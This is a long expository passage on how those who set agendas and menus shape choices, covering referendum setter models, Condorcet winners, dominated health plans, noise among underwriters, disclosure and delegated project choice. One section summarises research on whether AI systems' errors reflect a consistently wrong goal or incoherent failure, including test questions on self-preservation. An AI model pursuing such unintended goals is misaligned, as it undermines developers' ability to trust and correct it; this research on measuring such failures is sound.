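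Uncertainty about the vote would explain both. A setter who can't predict the vote runs a greater risk of losing when she asks for a bigger budget, so if she dislikes risk she will ask for less. This fits the finding in *Private demands for public capital*, a study of school bond referendums, that school boards act like risk-averse budget maximisers. It fits less well with Peirce (2016), who examined every local bond referendum in Ohio from 1963 to 1987. About half failed, but most of the projects eventually passed. A setter who can keep making proposals, as in Oregon, may lose little when a vote fails.

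Large school districts seem to push harder than small ones for more spending than the median voter wants. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1992) found that, among 544 New York districts in 1975–76, large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small districts' proposals were closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) similarly concluded that large Oregon districts, just before the safety net, used low fallbacks and implicit threats of closure to get more than the median voter wanted. Small-town superintendents may be more restrained because they meet their voters in daily life, but neither finding establishes the reason.

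Setters and voters may also disagree about what to fund, not just how much to spend. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, an unfinished project presented at a conference, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) compiled 7,511 votes on school bonds in eight US states. Voters passed 73% of the bonds, and the average yes vote across all of them, including those that failed, was eight points above the required share. Biasi and colleagues estimate that voters prefer more classroom space, while district officials prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. Their model assumes that districts are agenda setters, so it can't show that they are, but it can be used to estimate the effect of a stronger veto.

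In 2000, California lowered the majority that a school bond needs from two-thirds to 55%. Biasi and colleagues simulate the state without that change and find that districts would have invested substantially less in school buildings, with only small shifts in what they bought, and that student achievement would have grown 19% less. If this is right, a tougher veto would have restrained the setters mainly by stopping projects, including many that helped students, rather than by shifting money from athletic fields to classrooms.

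Swiss cantons give a rough idea of how much a veto can hold down overall spending. Some must hold a referendum on any spending project above a certain cost. Using data on all 26 cantons from 1980 to 1998, Feld and Matsusaka estimate that a mandatory referendum with a threshold of 2.5 million francs is associated with 19% less spending per head, even though officials could try to dodge the rule by, for example, splitting a $1.5 million road into two $750,000 roads. Some of the difference in spending may come from voters who dislike spending and therefore favour such rules.

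### An option that beats all the others

The superintendent in Romer and Rosenthal's model keeps the median budget off the ballot. If she had to include it, it would win, because it is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in a two-way vote. When a group votes on a Condorcet winner, a chair who controls only the order of two-way votes can't change the result.

A budget committee has three members, whose ideal budgets are 60, 100 and 200. The committee ends up with 100 whichever pair the chair puts to a vote first. If she starts with 60 against 200, the winner is 60, which then loses to 100. If she starts with 100 against either of the others, 100 wins both votes. Looking ahead neither helps nor hurts the members, because anyone who considers voting to eliminate 100 knows that the committee would then end up with a budget that a majority likes less.

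On a single scale, as in this committee, the median voter's ideal is a Condorcet winner whenever the number of voters is odd. This holds even if preferences are asymmetric, as long as each voter likes options less the further they are in either direction from that voter's ideal.

With two or more dimensions, a Condorcet winner exists only if voters' ideal policies are balanced in a way that is rare. If everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal, any straight line through the winning point on a two-dimensional map must leave no more than half the voters on either side. A small change in one person's ideal is usually enough to upset this balance, and then McKelvey's cycles become possible.

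A short list of options may well have a Condorcet winner even if the options don't fall on an obvious scale. Three voters can each rank three options in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, there would be a Condorcet winner 17 times out of 18. A winner becomes less likely as the list gets longer. Real preferences aren't random, though, and a setter who can choose which options go on the list can look for an option that creates a cycle.

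The fallback can also create a cycle. In the bridge example, voters' preferences over the cost of a new bridge lie on a single scale, so the middle voter's favourite beats every other new bridge. But the old bridge isn't on that scale. Romer and Rosenthal show that if it is moderately good, the other two voters may vote together to keep it rather than build the middle voter's favourite, even though a different majority would replace it with some other design. Every option then loses to another. If the old bridge is good enough, it becomes the Condorcet winner.

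Even a clear Condorcet winner protects a group against only some of a setter's tactics. The mixed fleet in the flying-club example was a Condorcet winner, but the chair could still defeat it by grouping the options. A setter who alone controls proposals can defeat the winner even more effectively by never proposing it.

### Rival proposals and amendments

A chooser who can propose options doesn't have to wait for the setter to offer a good one. Suppose the three-member committee has a fallback of 0 and a chair who wants the largest budget possible. With sole control of proposals, she gets 200. If the member who wants 60 can offer one amendment, the committee votes first between the chair's figure and his, then between the winner and the fallback.

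If the chair still proposes 200, he offers 60, which passes because the middle member prefers it to 200. If she proposes 120, he needs a figure closer to 100 than 120 is, so he offers 81 and wins again. If she proposes 110, he offers 91. The further her proposal rises above 100, the smaller the final budget, down to his ideal of 60. Her best proposal is 100, which no amendment can beat. A single opponent with one amendment has therefore cut the budget from 200 to 100 without raising the fallback.

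Outside such an example, somebody has to bear the expense of making the rival proposal. Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters who want low spending would gain a lot from weakening the setter's monopoly but might find it expensive to organise. They leave open whether competition would bring budgets all the way down to the median or leave the setter with some of her advantage. The setter does not want to supply the competition herself. In *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) predict that a district allowed to put two budgets to the vote at once should put up only one.

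Legislators usually have more chances than voters in a school referendum to trade votes, build coalitions and offer alternatives, though how many depends on procedure. Members of the US House can amend a bill on the floor under an open rule but not under a closed rule, which leaves them in much the same position as Oregon's voters.

The right to amend doesn't always help the majority. On one of Riker's explanations, it let opponents of aid sink the 1956 school construction bill. In the three-member committee, the right to amend leads to 100 because no other option can beat it. When a group has no such option, every amendment can be beaten, and a member who may propose amendments can exploit cycles as a chair can, so the influence moves from one setter to another.

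Laboratory experiments give some indication of what happens when members lack this right. In Plott and Merlob's experiments, nobody could bring back an option that both subcommittees had passed over, and groups tended to choose the administrator's target. The agenda still influenced the groups that Cohen and colleagues studied, despite discussion. Discussion may help members see where an agenda is heading, but they also need a way to change it. A better test would give some groups the right to add an option before the final vote and compare them with groups without it.

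### When protection makes capture worthwhile

Interest groups often have a stake in a decision too, and they can pay members, or help them win elections, in return for their votes. *Agenda Control, Committee Capture, and the Dynamics of Institutional Politics* (1986) models a legislative committee whose members have limited foresight and adjust over time to pressure from both voters and interest groups. In this model, agenda control is weaker than political scientists usually assumed, and interest groups can make themselves worse off by capturing the committee.

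Anesi and Yu (2025) reach a more worrying conclusion. In their model of repeated policy choice, the conditions that protect a committee from agenda manipulation are also conditions under which it is worthwhile for an interest group to capture a single decision.

An invented example with three yearly budgets shows how this can happen. The chair of the committee with ideals of 60, 100 and 200 again has sole control of proposals. Each year's fallback is the previous year's budget, as under Oregon's safety net, and the committee starts at 100. The chair wants a larger budget, but no increase can win a majority.

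A building contractor earns 50 cents on every extra dollar in the budget. The middle member's ideal budget is 100, but he will vote for a different one if somebody pays him a dollar for every dollar it moves away from that. In the first year the contractor pays him $50, and he joins the member who wants 200 in approving 150. That becomes the fallback for the second year. Two of the three members want to go back to 100, but they can't propose it and the chair won't, so the budget stays at 150 in the second and third years. The contractor earns $25 a year, or $75 over the three years, for a single payment of $50.

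A committee with weaker protection has a fallback of 80 every year, regardless of what it spent the year before. The chair gets a budget of 120 each year. The contractor can still buy a budget of 150, this time for $30, because the middle member would have ended up 20 away from his ideal anyway. But the following year the fallback is 80 again and the budget drops back to 120. The contractor has paid $30 to earn $15, so it is better off not buying the larger budget. Over three years this committee spends 360, while the better-protected one spends 450 once the contractor has captured it.

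The first committee is safe from its chair because, at any budget between 100 and the highest she wants, no change appeals to both her and a majority. For the same reason, a budget in that range stays in place even if a bribe put it there. When a decision is manipulable, in Ali and colleagues' sense, only the setter's favourite outcome is stable. She will keep finding changes to any other outcome that a majority accepts, so an interest group that buys one can expect to lose it after a few more votes.

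The example assumes that the middle member thinks only about the current year. If he realised that the committee would be stuck with 150, he would want $150 for his vote, twice what the contractor stands to earn. The example also assumes that nobody outbids the contractor, although the member who wants 60 has good reason to try. Finally, it assumes that only the chair can make proposals. If either of the other members could propose 100 in the second year, it would pass, and the contractor would have paid $50 for one year's profit of $25.

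## The case that reasoning errors are the larger risk

The right to refuse or amend a proposal helps only a chooser who can tell a good option from a bad one. People who see reasoning errors as the larger risk doubt that choosers reliably can. They think a chooser often passes over a good available option because she misread it, got the arithmetic wrong or was having a bad day, even when nobody is working against her. If they are right, a college that wants better hires should worry less about its search committee and more about how the dean reads the memos.

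It is hard for an outsider to prove that somebody chose badly. If the dean hires Marsh over Lindqvist, she may value something in Marsh that the outsider doesn't. The most convincing evidence therefore comes from choices where one option is worse than another for everybody.

### Health plans that nobody should choose

Suppose an employer offers two health plans that cover the same treatments at the same hospitals. Plan A costs an employee $1,600 a year in premiums and has a $500 deductible, the amount she pays for her own care before the insurer pays for the rest. Plan B costs $1,000 and has a $1,000 deductible. If she needs no care that year, B saves her $600. If she spends a month in hospital, she pays $2,100 under A and $2,000 under B. Since B is cheaper whatever happens, economists say it *dominates* A.

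Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied employees' choices of health plans at a US firm. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split costs with the employee, and nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical high-deductible plan. Most of the 23,894 employees chose a dominated plan, and those who did overspent by an amount equal to 24% of their premiums. Low-paid employees were more likely to make the mistake, and most employees did not move to a cheaper plan the following year.

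Fear of illness can't explain these choices, because the high-deductible plan is cheaper in bad years too. Bhargava and colleagues used experiments with hypothetical choices to test other kinds of explanation, such as that an employee might prefer a low deductible because she couldn't find $1,000 at short notice. They concluded that neither an informed wish to avoid deductibles nor the length or complexity of the menu was the main reason. That leaves misunderstanding as the most likely cause, perhaps helped by how the word "deductible" frames a cost.

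Many employees whose employers match retirement contributions also contribute too little to collect the full match. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) investigates how this mistake is connected to choosing a dominated health plan, using personnel records and a survey from a large public university. Unlike choosing a dominated health plan, though, forgoing the match might reflect a real need for cash today.

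The health plan study is unusually clear evidence of reasoning errors, because the better plan was on the menu and employees needed only subtraction to find it. But Bhargava and colleagues picked this firm because its prices made mistakes easy to identify, so their figure doesn't estimate how often people choose badly in general. Most menus, including the dean's shortlist, contain no option that is worse than another in every circumstance.

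### One case, fifty underwriters

Researchers can look for errors in harder decisions by giving several experts the same case. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) is about judgments that vary when they should agree, as when two doctors diagnose identical patients differently. This variation is noise, whereas *bias* pushes judgments in the same direction. Researchers have studied bias far more, according to *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony.

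Two of the book's authors tested an insurance company for noise. In Kahneman's account, quoted in *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), about fifty underwriters read a case and each put a dollar value on it. The measure of their disagreement is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. If one asks for $9,500 and the other for $16,700, the difference is $7,200, which is 55% of their $13,100 average.

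strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports the same median difference among the company's underwriters, and 43% among its claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out. Asked how much variation they expected between experts, 828 executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10%.

This method doesn't require anyone to know the correct premium. As Collins writes in a blog post on measuring noise, "Two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right." Whatever the correct premium is, the errors of the two underwriters in the example must add up to at least $7,200, so their average error is at least $3,600.

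Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives Kahneman's reason for thinking that high and low quotes don't balance out across a year's business. The company loses money on both the $9,500 quote, which probably wins business at too low a price, and the $16,700 quote, which sends the customer to a competitor.

These underwriters could name any premium they liked, so no setter steered them towards a bad figure by leaving out a better one. This makes the audit useful evidence for the reasoning-error view. Its weakness is that people can disagree without making a mistake by their own standards. One underwriter may think the company should take more risks than another does. The problem is worse for criminal sentencing. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Such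 a gap is unfair to defendants, but some of it presumably comes from judges who sincerely disagree about how harsh the law should be.

If an underwriter prices the same risk differently on Monday and Wednesday, with no new information, a difference in values is unlikely to be the reason. Kahneman also reports this kind of variability within one person, but the 55% figure measures disagreement between people, which may partly reflect different values. The figure therefore probably overstates how much of the gap is reasoning error as this debate defines it.

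### When a shorter menu helps

If choosers make mistakes, adding options to a menu can hurt them. A longer menu is more likely to include something that suits each person, but it also gives them more ways to choose badly. Mikhalishchev (2023), in *Optimal menu when agents make mistakes*, works out when the harm from mistakes outweighs the benefit of variety. In his model, the menu is set by a planner who wants the choosers to do well and knows the range of their tastes, but can't pick for each of them.

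A mattress shop with two customers illustrates the model. On a firmness scale from 0 to 100, one customer sleeps best at 45 and the other at 55. Each customer's loss is the square of the difference between her ideal firmness and that of the mattress she buys. If the shop stocks a 45 and a 55, a customer who picks correctly loses nothing and one who picks wrongly loses 100. If it stocks only a 50, both customers lose 25. Offering both mattresses is therefore better as long as the chance of a wrong pick is below a quarter.

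That chance depends on how well customers can judge firmness in the shop. Suppose each customer misjudges each mattress by up to *b* points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely, and picks wrongly when her errors make the softer mattress seem firmer. For *b* of at least 5, the chance of a wrong pick is ½(1 − 5/*b*)². With *b* at 10, the chance is 12.5% and the average loss from the two-mattress menu is 12.5, half the loss from a single 50. With *b* at 25, the chance rises to 32% and the average loss to 32, so customers would be better off if the shop offered only the 50.

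The planner can also change the options themselves. When *b* is 10, the best menu is roughly a 43 and a 57. Neither is quite what anyone wants, but customers confuse them less often, and the average loss falls to about 10. As *b* grows further, the loss from a wrong pick matters more, and the best two mattresses move back towards the middle. Mikhalishchev proves that for two choosers a single option is best once *b* reaches four times the distance from each chooser's taste to the midpoint, which is 20 points in this example.

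This result holds only when people misjudge the options. If customers can read the firmness label but are unsure what they like, a second option still helps unless they choose completely at random. A customer whose sense of her own ideal is off by up to 25 points picks the wrong mattress 40% of the time, more often than before. But if the shop stocks a 49 and a 51, the average loss is 24, slightly less than the 25 from a single 50. An error about her own taste shifts her distance from every option in the same way, so spacing the options out can't reduce mistakes, while putting them close together reduces the loss from each mistake.

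Mikhalishchev finds the same pattern in simulations with seven tastes. As errors grow, the best menu gets shorter if choosers misjudge the options, but if they misjudge their own tastes, it keeps seven distinct options that move closer together.

The employees in *Choose to Lose* seem to have misunderstood their plans, and that kind of error can justify a shorter menu. But the model assumes that mistakes are independent, and the employees' mistakes leaned towards low deductibles. The experiments also suggest that the employees would have made many of the same mistakes on a shorter menu if it still included a dominated plan. A firm in this position should consider which plans to remove before it considers how many to offer.

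### Inconsistent errors in AI systems

Researchers have asked a related question about AI systems. When a system does something its developers didn't intend, is it consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or is it failing in a different way each time? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the same system the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

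Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the system's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the system always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

On a question with four possible answers, of which A is correct, a system that answers B thirty times out of thirty has an error-incoherence of 0. Another system might answer A fifteen times and B, C and D five times each. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the option picked and 0 for the rest, and measure error as squared distance from the correct answer. Right answers then have an error of 0 and wrong ones an error of 2, so the average error is 1. The average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), and its squared distance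 from the correct answer, 1/3, is the bias term. The other 2/3 is variance, so error-incoherence is 2/3. Hägele and colleagues use a different measure of distance for their headline results on multiple-choice questions, but report that this one gives similar results.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which they describe as frontier systems in summer 2025. Newer models have since overtaken these. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety-related behaviour such as self-preservation. On all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

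Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might produce this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. However, *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that longer reasoning can make more of a question's possible answers look plausible, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

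The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimizing a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

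A blogger writing as RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the results on model size are mixed at best. In another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objects to the measure because a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. An extremely capable system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score as highly incoherent. In comments on the post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for AI safety. They stood by the link between task length and incoherence, and by their claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

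The finding about long tasks gives the reasoning-error view some support. It suggests that when these systems fail on such tasks, they often fail as the underwriters do, without consistently favouring a particular wrong answer. But the tests could not have found much evidence for the rival view. A multiple-choice question always includes the correct answer among its options, so a system can't fail by leaving it out. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks on which they believed the training goal matched the intended one, and they expect bias to dominate where the two differ.

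Inconsistent errors are at least easier to reduce than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. An insurer could likewise average several underwriters' quotes, provided their errors were independent. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares or restore an option that nobody was shown.

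### Who put the bad option there?

People made many of these errors while choosing from menus that someone else had set. An employee can choose a dominated health plan only if her employer offers one, so those who believe that menu-setters can steer outcomes can also cite *Choose to Lose* as evidence. The employer decided which plans were available, and the majority who chose carelessly spent more as a result.

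Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared high- and low-deductible plans at firms that offer both. They estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates at roughly half of these firms, and that choosing it typically saves an employee more than $500 a year. They also present evidence that employers may create dominated plans unintentionally. If the people in the low-deductible plan have higher average medical costs, for example because sicker employees prefer it, an employer that passes the difference on to them can charge them more for the lower deductible than the lower deductible could ever save them.

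This explanation suggests that employers needn't be trying to trap anyone, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a setter can determine an outcome by accident, as the search committee did when it lost Okafor's file.

A better answer is that removing a bad option is different from hiding a good one. An employee offered both plans A and B gets the better plan, B, if she does the arithmetic. If the employer offered only A, doing the arithmetic wouldn't help her. Removing A saves a careless employee between $100 and $600 a year and costs a careful one nothing. If B is removed instead, the careful employee loses that same amount, while the careless one is unaffected because she was going to choose A anyway.

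The distinction works well when anyone can verify that an option is bad, as with a dominated plan, but less well when the setter has to use judgement. The mattress shop has to know what its customers like and how badly they misjudge firmness, and care more about how they sleep than about which mattress earns it the most. A search committee that left Okafor off its list could claim that it was sparing the dean a confusing third name, and the dean couldn't tell whether that was true without seeing Okafor's file.

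An employer can often correct the error without removing any options. It could keep plan A and print next to it that plan B costs less in every possible year. An employee with an unusual reason to want A could still choose it, and anyone who doubted the note could check it against the prices.

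## Whether choosers notice and correct for missing options

A dean who gets two names can't read the file of Okafor, who was left off the list, but she can wonder why there are only two. One argument in economics holds that if a chooser treats silence as a bad sign, whoever sets the options gains nothing by withholding any and may as well show them all.

### Why hiding things should backfire

In *Mind The (Information) Gap*, Sah and Read attribute this argument to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who both published on it in 1981, and to others. Sah and Read explain it with the example of a student who took four courses but tells an employer only three of her grades, two As and a B. The possible grades are A, B, C, D and F.

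If the missing grade were an A, she would have reported it, so the employer rules out an A. B is then the best grade she could be hiding, but a student with a B would have reported it too, to keep the employer from suspecting something worse. The same reasoning rules out C and then D, and the employer concludes that the grade is an F. Economists call this *unravelling*. If everybody reasons this way, only a student with an F has nothing to lose by hiding her grade, and hiding it doesn't help her.

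This works only if the employer knows that there was a fourth course and which grades were possible. The student must have the grade available, be unable to fake it, and be able to send it at no cost. Both must agree on which grades are better, and each must know that the other knows all this. If transcripts are expensive, for example, a student may leave out a grade only because they couldn't afford the transcript.

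When an option is missing from a menu, the chooser should suspect that it is a good one. The student hides a grade that the employer would dislike, but the committee hides a candidate whom the dean would like too much. A suspicious dean should therefore assume that the missing candidate is the best in the pool, and refuse to appoint anyone until she sees the file. If she knows that exactly three people applied, she can force the committee to include Okafor by announcing that she will choose only from a list of three.

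A dean can't correct for missing options if she doesn't know how many exist. A list of two names may include every candidate, or only two of forty. If she rejects every short list, she will reject some that were drawn up honestly, and even a long list can be incomplete. She can ask how many people applied, but she can't count those who would have applied if they had seen the advertisement, or the ways of filling the post that nobody suggested.

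### Restricting what the setter may propose

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a setter who knows which projects are available and a chooser who can see and judge only the one he proposes. In the basic version, she can't pay him for good proposals, so she can only announce in advance which kinds of project she will allow. He then picks the permitted project he likes best.

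Suppose project A is worth 10 to the setter and 1 to the chooser, and project B is worth 6 to the setter and 8 to the chooser. A is always available, and B is available with probability q. If the chooser allows any project, the setter always picks A and she gets 1. If she only allows projects worth at least 4 to her, he picks B when it is available, and otherwise she gets nothing. Her average payoff is then 8q, so the requirement benefits her if q is above 1/8.

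The chooser needs only a rough idea of how often B exists, and doesn't have to notice that it is missing. If B exists half the time, the requirement raises her average payoff from 1 to 4, even though in the other half of cases she turns down A, which was worth something to her, and gets nothing.

Refusing A whenever B is missing is also hard to stick to. When the setter reports that B isn't available this time, the chooser would rather have A than nothing. But if he expects her to give in, he will report that B is unavailable every time, and she will be back to getting 1.

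Armstrong and Vickers's 2008 working paper of the same title explains that the idea came from merger policy. A firm may have several possible mergers but propose only one to the competition authority. If the authority approves any merger that raises the total of profits and consumer benefits, the firm will propose the most profitable of these, even if another would raise the total by more. The authority may therefore achieve a higher total by approving only mergers that don't harm consumers. But it will then block some worthwhile mergers when the firm has no alternative.

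How strict the rule should be depends on how many projects the setter is likely to have. Turning down a project that is barely worth having costs the chooser almost nothing, and it sometimes makes the setter bring out a much better one. In one of the working paper's examples, a project's value to the setter, u, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its value to the chooser anything from −1 to 1. The two values are unrelated, and the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the chooser cares only about her own payoff, she should allow a project when its value to her is at least

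r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

The minimum is 0 for a project that the setter doesn't care about. For the project he would like most (u = 1), it is 1/3 if he has two projects on average, 1/2 if he has four, and about 0.93 if he has fifty. By this logic, a dean should set the highest bar for the candidates the committee most wants, especially if there were many candidates. She would first have to find out how much the committee wants them.

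The working paper also considers a chooser who demands to see every option. This secures her favourite project if she knows how many projects there are, but fails if she doesn't. It can also fail if the setter can make up extra options. A firm told to propose two mergers could propose the one it wants and a slightly worse version of it.

If the setter has to search for projects instead of having them from the start, a strict rule can discourage him from looking. Armstrong and Vickers find that the chooser may then want to allow some projects that are bad for her, because the prospect of getting one of them keeps him searching.

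### When the chooser can't estimate the odds

A chooser facing a decision for the first time may have no idea what q is. Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, look for a rule she can use anyway. They define her *regret* as the value to her of the best available project, minus the value she can expect from the project chosen under her rule. They want the rule that makes her largest possible regret as small as possible.

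Accepting anything leaves her with a regret of 7 when B was available, and accepting only B leaves her with a regret of 1 when it wasn't. She can improve on both rules by always accepting B and accepting A 60% of the time. The setter then expects 6 from proposing A, the same as he gets from B, so he has no reason to hide B. Her regret is 0 when B is available and 0.4 when it isn't. If she worries that he might still propose A when the payoffs are tied, she can accept A slightly less often.

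Guo and Shmaya prove that when the setter can propose only one project, the chooser's best rule is to always accept a project that is good enough for her, and to accept any other project with a probability that falls as its value to the setter rises.

The chooser can do better still if the setter may propose several projects at once. Suppose she accepts A about 62% of the time when he proposes it alone. A setter who has both projects will then show both only if he expects at least 6.2. She can give him that by choosing A about 5% of the time and B the rest of the time. This lowers her largest possible regret from 0.40 to about 0.38. The gain is small here, but Guo and Shmaya find a significant one in their general model, where many different projects are possible. To obtain it, the setter needs to propose only two projects, the one he would have proposed anyway and the chooser's favourite.

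They cite searches for business school deans, where committees usually put forward several finalists, as an example of this practice. But the second name helps because the rule gives the committee a reason to include it. If a college merely requires two names, its committee has no reason to send Okafor rather than Marsh. The chooser must also be free to reject everyone, since otherwise the setter will propose only his favourite and get it.

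It is doubtful that anyone could follow such a rule. Armstrong and Vickers find it hard to imagine a chooser committing to accept proposals at random. Guo and Shmaya reply, in effect, that universities already do something like it, because in faculty hiring "no slot is ever guaranteed". But a dean can be unpredictable to a committee without accepting A exactly 60% of the time, and at 70% the setter in the example would go back to hiding B.

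### Reporting only some of the options

In *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026), the setter reports as many of his feasible "technologies" as he likes, and the chooser can use any he reports. One example is a civil servant who knows which reforms are workable. The minister can judge a reform once he describes it, but she can't identify it or carry it out without him.

Knowing that an official in her department is withholding a workable plan doesn't help a minister much, because she can't adopt it until somebody writes it down. She can threaten to choose whichever of her existing options he likes least if he conceals anything, but the strength of that threat depends on how much he dislikes that option.

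When she doesn't know which projects he has, her rule must never leave him worse off for reporting more of them. For example, if she knew that only A existed, she would choose it and he would get 10, but if she knew that both A and B existed, she would choose B and he would get 6. Reporting B would therefore lower his payoff by 4, so he would not report it.

To prevent this, she can promise him the same expected payoff whatever he reports. If she promises 6, she accepts A 60% of the time when it is the only project and chooses B when he reports both. Her average payoff is 8q + 0.6(1 − q). This exceeds the 1 she gets from allowing anything if q is above 2/37, or about 5%, whereas refusing A outright required q to be above 12.5%. Gan and Li prove that the best rule consists of stretches where the chooser acts as if she knew everything and stretches where, as here, the setter gets no extra reward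 for a better report.

The proof assumes that the possible sets of options are nested, so that one setter's set always contains the other's. This is plausible for two engineers if one can do everything the other can and more, but less so for a search committee, whose set may be Lindqvist and Okafor one year and Lindqvist and someone else the next.

In each of these models, the chooser must also know roughly what options could have been available, recognise the value of any option she is shown, and keep her word. Rewarding disclosure can only get the setter to reveal options he knows about, not ones he has lost by accident.

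### Whether people notice a gap

Most people don't write rules like these, so it matters whether they react to omissions at all. Sah and Read ran six experiments using online profiles of doctors. In the first, 493 people imagined looking for a doctor. They saw four of a doctor's five patient ratings, each out of 100, and guessed the fifth. People who read that the researchers had removed the rating at random guessed 77 on average. Those told that the doctor "did not provide" it guessed 76, a difference that could easily be chance. When the profile said that the doctor "refused to provide" it, the average guess fell to 70.

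The second experiment measured how much a doctor could gain by hiding a poor rating for trustworthiness. The 1,104 participants knew that doctors in the area had five ratings. Some saw a profile with the missing rating marked in one of several ways, while others saw the actual rating. Sah and Read compared how likely people were to choose the doctor in each case and calculated a break-even rating, below which a doctor does better to hide the actual rating.

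| What the profile showed | Break-even rating (lowest possible 51, highest 99) |
|---|---|
| No row for trustworthiness | 87 |
| A row with a blank space | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 |

A doctor with a rating of 60 would do slightly better by refusing to publish it, even if the profile states the refusal. If unravelling were complete, the break-even rating would be 51. Asking people to estimate the missing rating before they said how likely they were to choose the doctor made no significant difference.

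In the third experiment, 709 people considered a doctor whose rating, on a scale of one to five stars, was missing. When asked why it was missing, 86% gave a reason that involved a deliberate decision by the doctor, so most people can work out that missing information may have been withheld on purpose. But only one concluded that the doctor probably had one star. On average, participants thought the doctor would withhold ratings below a little over three stars.

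Ignoring a missing rating is less naive than it sounds, because people who decide what to disclose often withhold ratings well above the lowest. Sah and Read asked 310 other people to play the doctor and decide what to publish. A trustworthiness rating of 50 was published by 28% of the participants who had it, a 70 by 54%, and an 80 by 88%. If equal numbers of doctors had each of these ratings, the average hidden rating would be about 60, compared with 67 for all the doctors. A patient who assumed a hidden rating was 30, the lowest in the area, would therefore be much further off than one who ignored the gap. A small group of 56 physicians and other health professionals behaved like the lay participants, and few people in either group mentioned what patients might infer from a missing rating.

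Being able to compare doctors did not reliably lead students to correct for missing information. In the fourth experiment, 117 students could move between four profiles, some of which included information that others lacked. One doctor had a trustworthiness rating of 50 and a strong conflict of interest. Students who saw these facts gave a 45% likelihood of choosing him. The likelihood was 70% when the rows with these facts were absent from his profile, 67% when they were blank, and 48% when they said "declined to disclose". Sah and Read describe the last result as the maximum scepticism that game theory predicts. That is too strong, because maximum scepticism would mean assuming the lowest possible rating, which was 30, not 50. With only about 30 students in each group, the test could also have missed a moderate difference. The result for absent rows is more relevant to menus. Those students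 could open fuller profiles of other doctors, yet they gave a much higher likelihood of choosing this one than students who saw the facts.

The field evidence that Sah and Read review is mostly consistent with the laboratory findings. In one study, nearly all low-fat salad dressings stated their fat content, compared with 60% of medium-fat and 20% of high-fat dressings. Film studios often skip advance screenings for critics when they expect bad reviews, and more people go to these films at first than would have gone after a bad review. Practice may help, but the evidence is mixed. Buyers in one experiment learned over several rounds to assume the worst about sellers who kept quiet, but participants in a later set of experiments didn't become that skeptical.

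All of this concerns missing facts about an option that people can see, and they have less to go on when the option itself is missing. The dean's memorandum has no blank row where Okafor should be, and the committee won't write that it declined to mention her. The closest parallel is the profile with no row at all, where hiding worked best. Sah and Read conclude that voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a legal duty on matters they consider important. The rule in *McCulloch* applies a similar idea to options, since under it patients don't have to guess that other reasonable treatments exist.

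### What a bad option gives away

People sometimes become suspicious of a menu because of what is on it. *Social inferences from choice context* (Bogard, Reiff and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments on dominated options, which no one should choose. In the first, 402 people imagined buying binoculars from an unfamiliar seller on Amazon. Everyone saw a cheaper pair and a more powerful pair. Half also saw a third pair that cost more than the powerful pair and magnified slightly less.

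The bad option made people distrust the seller more. Their distrust averaged 4.6 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.4 among those who saw only two pairs, and 83% said they would keep looking at other sellers, compared with 74.5%. They also expected the seller's binoculars to be lower quality.

Sellers sometimes include a bad option as a decoy to make a similar but better one look attractive, and the decoy had that effect here. When asked which pair they would buy if they had to buy from this seller, 84% chose the powerful pair, up from 72% without the decoy. But the decoy also made fewer people want to buy from him at all. If those who were still willing chose in the same proportions as everyone else, the decoy would have reduced the share of shoppers buying the powerful pair from about 18% to 14%.

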